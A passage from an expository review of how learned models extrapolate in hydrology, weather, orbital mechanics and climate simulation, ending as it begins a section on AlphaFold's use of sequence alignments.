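The ordinary LSTM also had the smallest average error on flood peaks in most categories, including floods rarer than once a century. The National Water Model was slightly better on floods with return periods of 25 to 100 years, but it had the advantage of being tuned on a period that did not exclude large floods. Frame and colleagues conclude that the common distrust of learned models in extreme floods is mistaken. *High Temporal Resolution Rainfall Runoff Modelling Using Long-Short-Term-Memory (LSTM) Networks* (2020) had earlier reported that an LSTM extrapolated well to the flooding from Hurricane Harvey and did better than a process-based model, though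 neither model had been tuned extensively.

These findings are compatible with the Swiss results. Frame and colleagues defined a rare flood separately for each river, so a flow withheld from one river's data may have been ordinary on a wetter river in the training set. The LSTM could predict many such floods well without approaching its upper limit. Baste and colleagues found the flattening mainly where predictions were close to that limit. In catchments where little rain reaches the river, the LSTMs often predicted more flow than the hybrid did. An LSTM can therefore be the best available model for a flood unprecedented on one river and still be unsuitable for designing a dam to withstand the largest physically possible flood.

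### Whether added physics helps

Frame and colleagues were surprised that the water-conserving LSTM did poorly. They had expected the constraint to help with unusually heavy rain, because an ordinary LSTM can lose the extra water. But the constrained version could also keep water out of the river by sending it to an internal store that represented losses such as evaporation, so conserving water did not by itself determine how much of it became a flood.

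In 2024 Kratzert and colleagues wrote that every attempt they knew of to add physics to a properly trained LSTM for river flow had made it less accurate. *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model* (2025), by Acuña Espinoza, Loritz, Kratzert and colleagues, reported a more favourable result. The hybrid performed about as well as an LSTM in most cases, and in the most extreme ones it had slightly lower errors and could produce higher peaks. A hybrid's flow comes from the stores of a conceptual model, and these stores do not have the LSTM's output ceiling.

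A warmer climate tests models differently, because temperature and snow change as well as the size of storms. Bohl, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid models generalize better to warmer climate conditions*, trained models on 918 Central European catchments with data from 1960 to 1990 and tested them on 2000 to 2023. The LSTM's median NSE fell by 0.04 to 0.05, compared with at most 0.03 for the hybrid and for HBV. The LSTM also overestimated the decline in high flows, predicting 7 to 13% when the measured decline was 4 to 10%. It was still the most accurate model in the warmer period. The hybrid's advantage was that its accuracy changed less, which matters more for projections decades ahead than for a forecast next week. In catchments dominated by snow, all the models lost a similar amount of accuracy.

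### When a straight line is the right answer

Networks built from ReLU units have no such ceiling. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Two of them are enough for a simple model of the runoff R, in millimetres, from a storm with rainfall x:

$$R(x)=0.5\max(0,\,x-50)+0.5\max(0,\,x-150)$$

The first 50 mm of rain soaks into the ground. Half of the next 100 mm runs off, and beyond 150 mm the ground is saturated and all additional rain runs off. For a 300 mm storm, the two units contribute 125 mm and 75 mm, giving 200 mm of runoff. Past 150 mm both units are active, so the formula is a straight line however large x becomes.

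Any ReLU network becomes linear far enough from its training data, because no more of its units switch on or off there. In the experiments in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, the networks' predictions outside the training range were almost perfectly linear, so the networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions.

Extrapolating in a straight line works when the true relationship is already straight at the edge of the training data and stays straight beyond it. If the catchment in the example follows the formula exactly, a network trained on storms of up to 200 mm can learn the final slope and predict 200 mm of runoff from a 300 mm storm. A network trained only on storms of up to 100 mm would continue the earlier slope and predict 125 mm, which is 75 mm too low even though its predictions have no ceiling.

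Training data that cover the range of each input separately do not ensure that a network will extrapolate correctly. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* proves that an idealised two-layer network will recover a linear relationship if the training data extend in every direction from the origin. If the data lack some combinations of inputs, such as heavy rain on deep snow, the network can extrapolate with the wrong slope.

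ReLU units are also hard to use inside an LSTM, which repeats its update for every day of the year. A value that grows by 2% at each step is nearly 1,400 times as large after 365 steps. The bounded functions that create the ceiling also help prevent this growth. When Baste and colleagues replaced the tanh that produces the hidden values with an unbounded function, training became unstable. They also tried a newer LSTM design with exponential gates, but its ceiling was 66 mm, lower than the original LSTM's.

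## Whether accurate predictors have learned the physics

An LSTM can forecast ordinary floods well even though its design keeps it from predicting the largest ones, so a good score does not prove that a model has learned how a system works. A more direct test is to give the model an artificial situation whose outcome physicists already know. Learned weather models pass some of these tests and fail others, and their failures may help explain why their forecasts are so accurate.

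### Artificial disturbances in Pangu-Weather

Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, ran four such tests on Pangu-Weather. They started from the average state of the atmosphere for a season, which is smoother than any real day in the training data. Left alone, the model would have changed this average state at every step, so they subtracted that change. If N is the model, x̄ the average state and x the disturbed state, each step was

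$$x(t+1)=N(x(t))-\left[N(\bar{x})-\bar{x}\right]$$

Without a disturbance, x equals x̄ and stays there. Any change therefore comes from the disturbance.

In one test, the researchers added an area of low pressure about 5.5 kilometres above the North Pacific without changing the wind. In the real atmosphere, air would accelerate toward the low, and the Earth's rotation would turn it until it circled the centre. Pangu-Weather produced the same sequence. After one hour, the added wind reached 5 metres per second and blew inward. After three hours, it reached 10 metres per second and had begun to turn clockwise. After six hours, it blew almost along the lines of equal pressure. The timing was also realistic, since the Earth's rotation at that latitude turns a pendulum's swing by a quarter circle in about nine hours. When the researchers put the low on the equator, where the turning effect of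 the Earth's rotation vanishes, the wind turned more slowly.

In another test, Hakim and Masanam placed a weak low in the tropical Atlantic. It grew into a hurricane only if its pressure started more than about 5 millibars below normal, and a strong low decayed when they removed all water vapour from the air. In a third test, steadily warming the tropical air by 0.1 °C a day set off waves that spread gradually into both hemispheres. No local disturbance affected the whole globe at once, though Hakim and Masanam had expected this because nothing in the training prevented it.

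These results are good evidence that Pangu-Weather learned more than how to match whole weather maps. But the agreement is only qualitative, because Hakim and Masanam compared the results with theory and earlier studies, not with a physics-based model run from the same states. The hurricane test is weaker evidence than the wind test. Pangu-Weather's training data contained many hurricanes, all in moist air, so it could have learned to associate the two without learning why moisture matters. Outside the tropics, wind and pressure are rarely as far out of balance as they were in the wind test, so the wind's gradual turn is harder to explain by memory of similar cases.

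### The butterfly effect

In a simple chaotic system, a small initial error e₀ grows exponentially at a fixed rate λ. The time until it reaches a size E that ruins the forecast is

$$t=\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{E}{e_0}$$

If errors double every two days, making the initial error ten times smaller adds 6.6 days to the forecast. Another tenfold improvement adds another 6.6 days, so better measurements could in principle extend forecasts without limit.

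The atmosphere is different because it has motion on many scales, and the smallest motions change fastest. An error in a thundercloud grows much faster than an error in the position of a large storm, and then spreads to larger scales. The smaller the initial error, the faster it grows. Suppose that one improvement in measurement adds two days to a forecast, and each further improvement adds half as much as the one before. The total gain would never exceed four days, however intelligent the forecaster. This limit is the butterfly effect in its strict sense. The evidence for it comes largely from physics-based simulations, since nobody can rerun the real atmosphere with one cloud changed.

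To look for the effect, researchers measure how quickly the winds diverge in an ensemble with almost identical starting states. A common measure is the difference kinetic energy, half the sum of the ensemble variances of the east–west wind u and the north–south wind v:

$$\mathrm{DKE}=\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\mathrm{Var}(u)+\mathrm{Var}(v)\right]$$

In ICON, a German physics-based model, the smallest differences in starting conditions grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two. Tobias Selz and George Craig reported in 2023 that Pangu-Weather does not behave this way. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues obtained the same result with their own learned models in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026). Small differences did grow, so the models were chaotic, but the growth rate did not depend on how small the differences were at the start.

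In a 2026 follow-up, Selz and Craig found that GenCast and the hybrid NeuralGCM also lack the butterfly effect. Some other models seemed to have it, but the rapid growth of small differences came from rounding errors in graphics processors and shrank or disappeared on ordinary processors.

Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning*, tested four ensemble models: GenCast, FourCastNet 3, the AIFS ensemble and the ensemble version of NeuralGCM. In all four, the differences between forecasts shifted to larger scales over time, as they should. But at scales of around 400 kilometres, the differences between NeuralGCM's forecasts started with less than a tenth of the energy of those in the IFS ensemble and never caught up. In the other three models, the differences started with about as much energy as in the IFS ensemble.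 That left no room for rapid growth at that scale, so the test gives little evidence about whether these models can produce it.

The three purely learned models also did not transfer energy from small scales to large ones as the IFS ensemble did, even though each had a realistic amount of energy at every scale. Chen and colleagues used only one starting date, in June 2021, so the result may not hold for other weather.

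The absence of the butterfly effect in learned models probably does little harm to everyday forecasts. Learned and physics-based models behave similarly when the initial differences are larger, and the IFS ensemble's starting states already differ at small scales by about as much as they ever will.

### Predicting yesterday's weather

Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks to predict what the weather was 24 hours earlier, which they call backcasting. These networks had the same design and training data as their forecasting networks, but with the inputs and targets swapped. They trained the networks on ERA5 data for 1979 to 2018 and tested them on data for 2020 and 2021.

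They measured skill by the anomaly correlation, which compares the predicted departure from normal, p, with the actual departure, a, at every point on the map. Apart from a weight for the area around each point, it is

$$\mathrm{ACC}=\frac{\sum_i p_i a_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}}$$

A perfect prediction scores 1, and meteorologists conventionally call a forecast skilful if it scores above 0.6. For the large-scale pressure pattern, the forecasts stayed above 0.6 for 9.1 days and the backcasts for 6.5 days.

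Backcasts that good should be practically impossible, because friction and mixing constantly erase small differences in the atmosphere. Heat in a metal bar is the simplest example. A temperature ripple with wavenumber k, which is higher for shorter ripples, shrinks over time as

$$T(t)=T(0)\,e^{-\kappa k^2 t}$$

where κ measures how fast the metal conducts heat. Suppose one ripple fades to a tenth of its size in an hour. A ripple half as long has four times the exponent, so it fades to a ten-thousandth. Running the equation backwards reverses the sign of the exponent, and a measurement error of 0.001 °C at the shorter length becomes 10 °C. For a ripple half as long again, the same error becomes 10 trillion degrees. A weather simulation run backwards should break down for the same reason, as simulations of simpler chaotic systems did when the researchers reversed them.

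The backcasting networks avoid this because they estimate which state usually comes before the present one, rather than running equations in reverse. A mature storm near Ireland today was probably a younger storm farther west yesterday, and a network can learn this from past weather maps without reconstructing every eddy that has since died out.

The past was still harder to predict than the future, so the networks had learned some of the difference between the two directions of time. The gap was widest in the tropics, where irreversible processes such as the release of heat in clouds are strongest. It also appeared in networks trained on output from the PlaSim climate model, whose forecasts of the pressure pattern stayed skilful about 1.6 to 1.9 times as long as their backcasts. This matters because PlaSim's output, unlike ERA5, is not continually corrected with observations. Those corrections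 might have made ERA5's weather artificially easy or hard to reverse.

### What the training data leave out

Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the backcasts, the missing butterfly effect and much of the forecast skill to coarse-graining, which means leaving small scales, fast changes or whole variables out of the data. For example, a thunderstorm can form and die out between two daily weather maps. A network trained on such maps can still learn how thunderstorms affect larger weather systems on average. Because it never simulates the storms, errors in them cannot grow rapidly and spread through its forecast.

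This would help explain a success that earlier researchers thought impossible. A 1994 estimate held that forecasting from past weather alone would take about 10³⁰ years of records. It assumed that forecasters would search the records for a close match to today's weather, whereas neural networks learn a smooth function that also covers weather between the recorded cases.

The researchers tested their explanation on the two-scale Lorenz 96 system, a simplified atmosphere with eight slow variables X, each coupled to 32 fast variables Y. With the constants they used, the equations are

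$$\frac{dX_i}{dt}=X_{i-1}(X_{i+1}-X_{i-2})-X_i+20-\sum_{j=1}^{32}Y_{i,j}$$

$$\frac{dY_{i,j}}{dt}=-100\,Y_{i,j+1}(Y_{i,j+2}-Y_{i,j-1})-10\,Y_{i,j}+X_i$$

The products move energy between neighbouring variables, the constant 20 supplies energy, and the last term in each equation links the slow and fast variables. The terms −X and −10Y act as friction, which is ten times as strong for the fast variables. One time unit corresponds to about five days of real weather.

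Because the equations are known, the researchers could choose exactly what to leave out. They trained 12 networks of the same design on either X alone or both X and Y, with steps equivalent to 36 minutes, three hours or six hours. Half of the networks predicted forwards and half backwards. The following growth rates are for tiny errors, measured in the slow variables:

| Source of the forecast | Growth rate λ (per unit of time) | Growth in one day at that rate |
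|---|---|---|
| True equations | 21.9 | About 80-fold |
| Network trained on X and Y, 36-minute steps | 26.8 | About 210-fold |
| Network trained on X, 36-minute steps | 3.05 | 1.8-fold |
| Network trained on X, six-hour steps | 2.81 | 1.8-fold |

The networks trained on X alone with six-hour steps behaved like the learned weather models. They forecast well, could also predict the past, and had no butterfly effect. In the networks trained on all the variables with the shortest steps, small errors grew rapidly and the backcasts diverged, much as in the true system. Their forecasts were also about seven times less accurate.

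All 12 networks minimised squared error, so blurring toward the average outcome cannot be the main reason for the missing butterfly effect. The loss of accuracy is harder to interpret. At the shortest step, the network trained on X and Y made errors in X about seven times as large as those of the network trained on X alone, even though it had more information. But it had to predict 264 values instead of eight, so its poor forecasting may partly reflect a harder training task.

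A second test used the four published versions of Pangu-Weather, which predict 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours ahead. With 24-hour steps, forecasts stayed skilful for 9.3 days, and small errors grew slowly. With one-hour steps, the smallest errors grew fastest and spread from small scales to large ones, but forecasts stayed skilful for only 2.0 days. Selz and Craig had not seen this rapid error growth because they never ran the one-hour version continuously.

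The one-hour version has to run 24 times to cover a day, which gives its own errors more chances to build up. That could explain much of the lost skill without any butterfly effect. It is less likely to explain the rapid growth of small errors, because shorter steps alone did not cause such growth in the Lorenz system. But the one-hour version also generated more small-scale variation than ERA5 contains and could become unphysical near the poles. In physics-based models, errors grow fastest where it is raining, but in the one-hour version this was not always true. The researchers therefore call the growth "butterfly-like" and do not claim that it is the real butterfly effect.

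Even with these doubts, the experiments show that a less realistic model can forecast better. Leaving out the fastest error growth seems to help in predicting next week's large-scale weather, but it would lead researchers to overestimate how far better measurements could extend forecasts. Hassanzadeh and colleagues expect the missing physics to matter most in climate simulations. They also ask whether it contributes to the failures on gray swans, but they did not test this.

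### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Planetary orbits are a simpler case because the law behind them is known exactly. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated 10 million solar systems with one to ten planets each. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each planet's next position from its earlier ones. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position (an R² above 0.9999).

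The researchers then tested whether the network had learned Newton's law, in which the force between a planet and its sun, with masses m₁ and m₂ and a distance r between them, is

$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

They retrained it briefly to predict forces, using the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits in our own solar system. A few examples should have been enough if the network already used something like force to predict orbits, but its predictions for the remaining points were poor. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities did well with the same number of examples, so the task was feasible.

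The researchers then retrained the network to predict the size of the gravitational force in thousands of solar systems, and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One of them, cos(cos(2.19m₁)), depended on only one of the two masses and not on the distance between them.

Because an orbit reveals almost nothing about a planet's own mass, Vafa and colleagues included two force values from each test orbit in the retraining data, enough in principle to work out the effect of the masses. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it too failed to recover Newton's law.

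The network could predict orbits without this law because each planet in the simulation follows an ellipse. Johannes Kepler described these ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and anyone who knows a planet's ellipse and its timing can predict its position without calculating a force. The researchers found a similar shortcut in networks trained on the board game Othello. When they retrained these networks to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions were often wrong but allowed the same next moves as the real board. The networks had learned enough about the board to predict legal moves, but not the full position. Adversarial tests look for this kind of shortcut in co-folding models of proteins too.

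*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the orbit result partly to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own code, initially random. Neighbouring positions therefore began with unrelated codes, and even after training the codes reflected the true positions only roughly (R² = 0.86). A network can hardly calculate distances from such imprecise positions, or a force that depends on those distances.

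Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers for the coordinates instead. They also added small random errors to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to cope with its own mistakes. This made the predictions more accurate, but the network still did not learn Newton's law. That required limiting it to the last two positions. With a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

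$$r_{t+1}\approx 2r_t-r_{t-1}+a\,\Delta t^2$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. The only missing quantity is the acceleration a, which depends on the force, so a network with just two positions has to calculate something equivalent to it. With 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse instead. The researchers looked for both kinds of information inside the trained networks:

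| Positions available to the network | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |

The network with 100 positions predicted orbits more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to errors in any one of them. Here too, the network closer to the underlying physics predicted less accurately.

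This reply shows that a transformer can represent the force under the right conditions, but not that it can use the law for new tasks, which is what Vafa and colleagues had tested. The problem was also easier, because every simulated sun had the same mass and the force depended only on the planet's position. The researchers found the force because they already knew what to look for, which would not be possible with an undiscovered law.

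The difference between the two networks should matter most when conditions change. If a second star passed through a solar system, the planets would no longer follow ellipses, but Newton's law would still give the pull of each star. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network based on forces would predict such unfamiliar cases more accurately, but they have not tested this.

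## Learned climate models in a warmer world

Climate prediction is a practical case of changed conditions because a climate model has to predict a climate that nobody has observed, while a weather model forecasts new events in a familiar one. The aim is to estimate how the statistics of weather will change with greenhouse gases, air pollution and land use (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate*), not to forecast the weather on a particular day in 2060.

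### Running a model for decades

A learned climate model usually works like a learned weather model, with each output becoming the next input. In *ACE2*, Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to predict the atmosphere 6 and 12 hours ahead, then used it to simulate 1940 to 2020, which takes about 118,000 steps.

Over that many steps, tiny errors can add up. If every step made the air 0.0001 °C too cold and nothing corrected it, a ten-day forecast would be off by 0.004 °C, but the 81-year run would end about 12 °C too cold. Errors can also push the model into states unlike any in its training data, where its predictions are likely to be worse.

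Researchers limit this drift by prescribing some conditions. At every step, ACE2 receives the recorded sea surface temperature and sea ice, the incoming sunlight and the global average concentration of carbon dioxide. The sea keeps the air above it close to its own temperature, so the simulated climate stays realistic even though the weather on any given day does not match the record. Researchers have long tested physics-based atmospheric models in the same way. However, the test supplies part of the warming that the model is meant to reproduce, because the warming of the oceans is an input.

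When Watt-Meyer and colleagues repeated an average year of these inputs, ACE2 ran for 1,000 years without becoming unstable or drifting. It can simulate about 1,500 years in a day.

### Where the physics enters

ACE2 is a purely learned model with 450 million weights, but its design enforces two physical rules exactly. The total mass of dry air stays constant, and the total water in the air, W, changes only through evaporation E and precipitation P:

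$$W_{t+1}-W_t=(E-P)\,\Delta t$$

ACE2's rules for conserving air and water stop it from slowly gaining or losing either. For example, if evaporation adds 0.7 mm of water in six hours, averaged over the globe, and precipitation removes 0.6 mm, the air must end up with 0.1 mm more. The rules do not determine where rain falls or how much the air warms. ACE2 does not exactly conserve energy, an important gap because greenhouse gases warm the planet by changing its energy budget.

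NeuralGCM, the hybrid model from the hurricane experiment, contains more physics. Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues (2023), in *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate*, combined an equation solver with a neural network. In simplified form, the state of the atmosphere x changes at the rate

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=D(x)+L(x,s)$$

where D comes from the equations of fluid motion, L is the neural network's output and s stands for the prescribed sunlight, sea temperature and sea ice. A simulation proceeds as follows:

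1. The program converts ERA5 data to the vertical levels that the solver uses, with a learned correction.
2. The solver calculates how large-scale air movement, pressure, gravity and the Earth's rotation change the wind, temperature and water in the air.
3. For each vertical column of air, the network estimates the effects of clouds, radiation, precipitation and small-scale motion. It uses the same weights for every column.
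4. The program adds the two rates of change and advances the state, then returns to the second step.

The researchers trained the network while it was connected to the solver, so its weights also reflect how the solver responds to its output.

NeuralGCM solves the fluid equations, which hold at any temperature, so its network does not have to extrapolate how air moves. But those equations do not include the greenhouse effect. The network handles radiation, through which carbon dioxide warms the planet, and carbon dioxide is not an input.

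The solver does not guarantee stability either. Only 22 of 37 simulations with NeuralGCM's coarsest version completed 40 years. In one failed run of a finer version, unrealistic small-scale temperature changes appeared on day 139 and had spread throughout the tropics by day 155.

### Why a correct past trend proves little

NeuralGCM and ACE2 both reproduce past warming well. All 22 stable NeuralGCM runs followed the global trend, and their regional temperature errors were smaller than those of 22 physics-based models given past sea temperatures. The version of ACE2 trained on ERA5 accounted for 93% of the year-to-year variation in global average air temperature, including the long-term rise.

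However, the oceans warmed while carbon dioxide increased, so the historical record cannot easily separate their effects. Suppose the sea warms by 1 °C while carbon dioxide rises by 100 parts per million, and the land warms by 1.5 °C. If s is the warming of the sea and c the rise in carbon dioxide, two formulas for the warming of the land fit equally well:

$$T=1.5\,s \qquad\text{and}\qquad T=0.5\,s+0.01\,c$$

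If the sea then warms by 2 °C with no change in carbon dioxide, the first formula gives 3 °C of warming over land and the second gives 1 °C.

Training on six-hour steps does little to resolve this. Doubling carbon dioxide initially adds about 4 watts of heating per square metre. Even if all of that heat stayed in the air, it would warm the atmosphere by less than 0.01 °C in six hours, which is hard to detect among ordinary changes in the weather.

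Watt-Meyer and colleagues tested ACE2 for this kind of confusion. They used a version trained on output from SHiELD, a physics-based model, and compared three simulations with the same rising sea temperatures:

| Simulation | Warming near the surface | Cooling in the stratosphere |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide rises as it did historically | About right | About right |
| Carbon dioxide stays at its 1940 level | Much of it disappears | Disappears |
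| Network trained without carbon dioxide as an input | Somewhat too weak | Somewhat too weak |

Carbon dioxide cools the stratosphere directly, so this cooling should disappear when the concentration is fixed. Most of the surface warming should remain, because the oceans are still warming. ACE2's warming over land near the poles depended too much on carbon dioxide. The network trained without carbon dioxide still wrongly predicted stratospheric cooling, so it must have learned to associate that cooling with warmer seas.

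### Forecasts that start in another climate

The evidence is more favourable when a learned model only has to forecast ten days of weather in a different climate. In *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate*, Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues (2024) ran AIFS, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather forecasts starting on every day of 1955, 2023 and 2049. The starting conditions for 1955 and 2023 came from analyses of real weather, and those for 2049 came from a physics-based simulation. Compared with 2023, 1955 was about 1.4 °C colder and the simulated 2049 was about 1.5 °C warmer.

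All three models made skilful forecasts in all three climates. Their temperature errors for 2049 were similar to those for 2023. The researchers conclude that the processes behind day-to-day weather may not change fundamentally as the planet warms.

But some forecasts drifted toward the climate of the training data. In 2049, AIFS forecasts cooled by 0.04 °C a day and Pangu-Weather forecasts by 0.07 °C. After ten days, the Pangu-Weather forecasts had lost nearly half of the temperature difference between 2023 and 2049. Part of this cooling was unrelated to the warmer climate, since Pangu-Weather forecasts also cooled by 0.03 °C a day in 1955 and 2023. GraphCast's global average temperature stayed steady only because cooling over land offset warming over tropical oceans. In 1955, AIFS and GraphCast forecasts warmed instead, by 0.3 °C in ten days.

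The models had no information about the ocean or sea ice, which probably contributed to the drift. The good scores for 2049 warrant some caution because they measure agreement with a simulation based on ECMWF's physics-based model, and both AIFS and GraphCast had received extra training on data from that model.

A ten-day forecast also begins with air that is already warm. A climate simulation has to maintain the right amount of warmth for decades.

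### Oceans warmed by 1, 2 and 4 degrees

To test this, Kochkov and colleagues ran NeuralGCM for 34 years with every sea surface warmed by the same amount. They compared the response with that of CESM, a physics-based climate model:

| Ocean warming | Runs that lasted 34 years | Response compared with CESM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 °C | 6 of 8 | Broadly similar |
| 2 °C | 6 of 8 | Broadly similar |
| 4 °C | 4 of 8 | Very different |

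With 1 or 2 °C of warming, NeuralGCM reproduced several expected changes, including extra warming near the poles and high above the tropics. Some tropical wind changes had the opposite sign from those in CESM. The simulations also drifted. After 34 years, the global temperatures of the 1 °C run and the unwarmed run differed by about 0.25 °C, once the added degree was subtracted. The comparison of responses used only one NeuralGCM run at each level of warming, all from a starting date for which every run happened to be stable.

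In a larger test, *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight learned and hybrid models from six groups. The learned parts were trained only on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2014, though one model's training years differed slightly. Each group simulated 1979 to 2024 five times with prescribed sea temperatures.

The rules excluded carbon dioxide as an input. Because its concentration rises steadily, a network can infer the date from it and memorise when events such as major El Niños occurred. Excluding it prevents this, but also meant that no model in the comparison could respond to carbon dioxide directly. This seems to have hurt ACE2 in particular, because its AIMIP version failed to reproduce the past warming trend, unlike a similar version that used carbon dioxide.

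Most of the models matched the average climate in ERA5 more closely than GFDL-CM4, a physics-based model, did. They had an advantage because they had trained on ERA5. When the researchers warmed the oceans by 2 or 4 °C, the models' responses diverged:

| Response to warmer oceans | Models |
|---|---|
| Air over the sea warms about as much as the water, and land warms more | NeuralGCM, DLESyM |
| General warming, but no extra warming over land | ArchesWeather, ArchesWeatherGen |
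| Too little warming over the sea, and cooling over land | ACE2.1-ERA5, cBottle, MD-1.5 |

We have no observations of a warmer world, but theory and physics-based models both predict that land should warm more than the sea, so cooling over land is implausible. cBottle had been among the better models at reproducing the regional pattern of warming from 1979 to 2014, so a good match to past trends did not ensure a plausible response.

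DLESyM is purely learned and still warmed the land, so success was not limited to models with built-in physics. It fills in sea temperatures over land by interpolation, and the experiment raised those values too, which may have helped. Some other models used fixed values over land, so warming the sea gave them unfamiliar temperature contrasts along every coast. Henn and colleagues found that these choices did not fully explain the differences between models. ACE2.1-ERA5, for example, did not use fixed values and still cooled the land.

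NeuralGCM did better in Henn and colleagues' test with 4 °C of warming than it did in the 2023 test. The two results are not directly comparable, because the model had changed and the later test covered surface temperature and rainfall, while the 2023 test covered temperature and wind throughout the atmosphere.

### Training on simulated climates

Physics-based models can generate training examples that are missing from the historical record. Researchers can use them to raise carbon dioxide while holding ocean temperatures fixed, warm the oceans while holding carbon dioxide fixed, or simulate a much hotter planet.

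*Deep learning to represent sub-grid processes in climate models* (2018) reports an early test of using a neural network to replace a climate model's calculations of small-scale processes, such as those in clouds. A network trained only on the present climate failed in a much warmer one. A network trained only on a simulation with oceans 4 °C warmer worked near the equator in the present climate but failed at the poles, which were colder than anything in its training data. A network trained on both climates also worked at the levels of warming in between.

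The failure at the poles suggests why uniform warming is hard for models trained on the present climate. A temperate sea that warms by 4 °C may resemble a sea closer to the equator today, so translocation can help there, but the warmest tropical seas would become warmer than any sea today.

Beucler and colleagues propose two minimum requirements for learned climate models. The models must take influences such as greenhouse gases as inputs that researchers can vary independently, and researchers must test the models outside their training distribution. Simulated climates help meet both requirements. Watt-Meyer and colleagues plan to train ACE2 on SHiELD simulations with a wider range of carbon dioxide concentrations. Lancelin and colleagues suggest that rare-event sampling could add extremes from future climates.

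More data may not be enough if training still uses only short forecasts. Changes in clouds can add to warming over decades but have little effect on the next few days of weather, so Kochkov and colleagues expect to need other training methods to capture them. Hassanzadeh and colleagues link the skill of weather models to coarse-graining, which also removes small-scale detail that may matter here. Kochkov and colleagues suggest using a physics-based calculation of radiation inside NeuralGCM, which would put the direct effect of greenhouse gases into the equations.

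A surrogate also reproduces its simulator's errors. If one simulator warms by 2.5 °C when carbon dioxide doubles and another by 4.5 °C, perfect surrogates of the two would differ by the same 2 °C. Beucler and colleagues note that testing a surrogate on simulations withheld from training shows only whether it matches the simulator, not whether it matches the Earth.

ACE2 can closely follow the data it was trained on. One version was trained on ERA5 and another on SHiELD output. In a ten-year test, each version's average climate was much closer to that of its own training source than ERA5 and SHiELD were to each other. The ERA5-trained version also reproduces the eastward movement of the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a pattern of tropical rain that travels over weeks. SHiELD doesn't simulate this oscillation realistically, so its output contains no good examples of the movement for a network to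 learn from.

### The uncertainty in physics-based models

Physics-based climate models have part of the same problem, because nobody can check them against a climate that has not occurred. Their formulas for clouds are approximations tuned partly to past conditions, and their estimates of how much the planet will warm when carbon dioxide doubles still differ considerably. They also tend to overestimate past warming high above the tropics, where NeuralGCM came closer to ERA5. Their advantage is that they calculate the effect of carbon dioxide from equations for radiation, rather than from a single historical trend.

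*A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the AIMIP models with five physics-based ones. Even with each model's average error removed, monthly temperatures over land from 1979 to 2014 typically differed by about 1.5 °C among the physics-based models and about 0.9 °C among the AIMIP models. The AIMIP models had all learned from the same data, so their closer agreement is not independent evidence that they are right.

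When the oceans were 2 °C warmer, the disagreement among the AIMIP models rose to about 1.2 °C, although the size of the increase depended heavily on which models the researchers included. The comparison did not include physics-based simulations with the same warming. In the historical climate, temperatures varied less in the AIMIP models than in ERA5, but the physics-based models had a larger error in the opposite direction.

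## How AlphaFold predicts protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids, usually a few hundred of them, that folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can check a predicted structure against a measured one, but measuring a structure can take years of laboratory work. When *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans et al., 2021) described the second version of DeepMind's AlphaFold, laboratories had measured the structures of about 100,000 different proteins, and biologists knew the sequences of billions.

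### Why simulation falls short

The physics-based approach simulates folding in small time steps, calculating the forces between the protein's atoms at each step and moving the atoms accordingly. Atoms vibrate so quickly that each step can cover only about two femtoseconds (two quadrillionths of a second), so simulating a protein that folds in a millisecond takes about 500 billion steps.

The forces also have to be very accurate. The relative amounts of time a protein spends in two shapes, A and B, depend on the difference in their free energies, G:

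$$\frac{p_A}{p_B}=e^{(G_B-G_A)/RT}$$

Here T is the temperature and R is a constant. At body temperature, a difference of 1.4 kilocalories per mole makes one shape ten times as common as the other, so an error of 2.8 kilocalories per mole makes the predicted ratio wrong by a factor of 100. A folded protein is often only 5 to 15 kilocalories per mole more stable than the unfolded chain, which leaves little room for error.

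According to *Starting at Go*, researchers had begun turning from physics alone to statistics drawn from evolution by about 2010. AlphaFold's main competitors were therefore other statistical and learned methods, rather than a simulation in daily use like HRES, which GraphCast overtook.

### What related proteins reveal

Many species have their own version of the same protein, with slightly different amino acids but nearly the same shape. Biologists line up these versions in a multiple sequence alignment. In this invented example, each letter stands for an amino acid:

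| Species | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | M | K | L | G | V | E | A | S |
| Chicken | M | E | L | G | V | K | A | S |
| Frog | M | K | L | G | I | E | A | S |
| Fish | M | E | L | G | I | K | A | S |

Positions 2 and 6 always change together. K (lysine) has a positive charge and E (glutamate) a negative one, so they attract each other. If a mutation turned the K at position 2 into an E, the two negative charges would repel each other and might destabilise the protein. A second mutation at position 6 could restore the attraction. The pattern suggests that the two positions touch in the folded protein, even though three other positions separate them along the chain.

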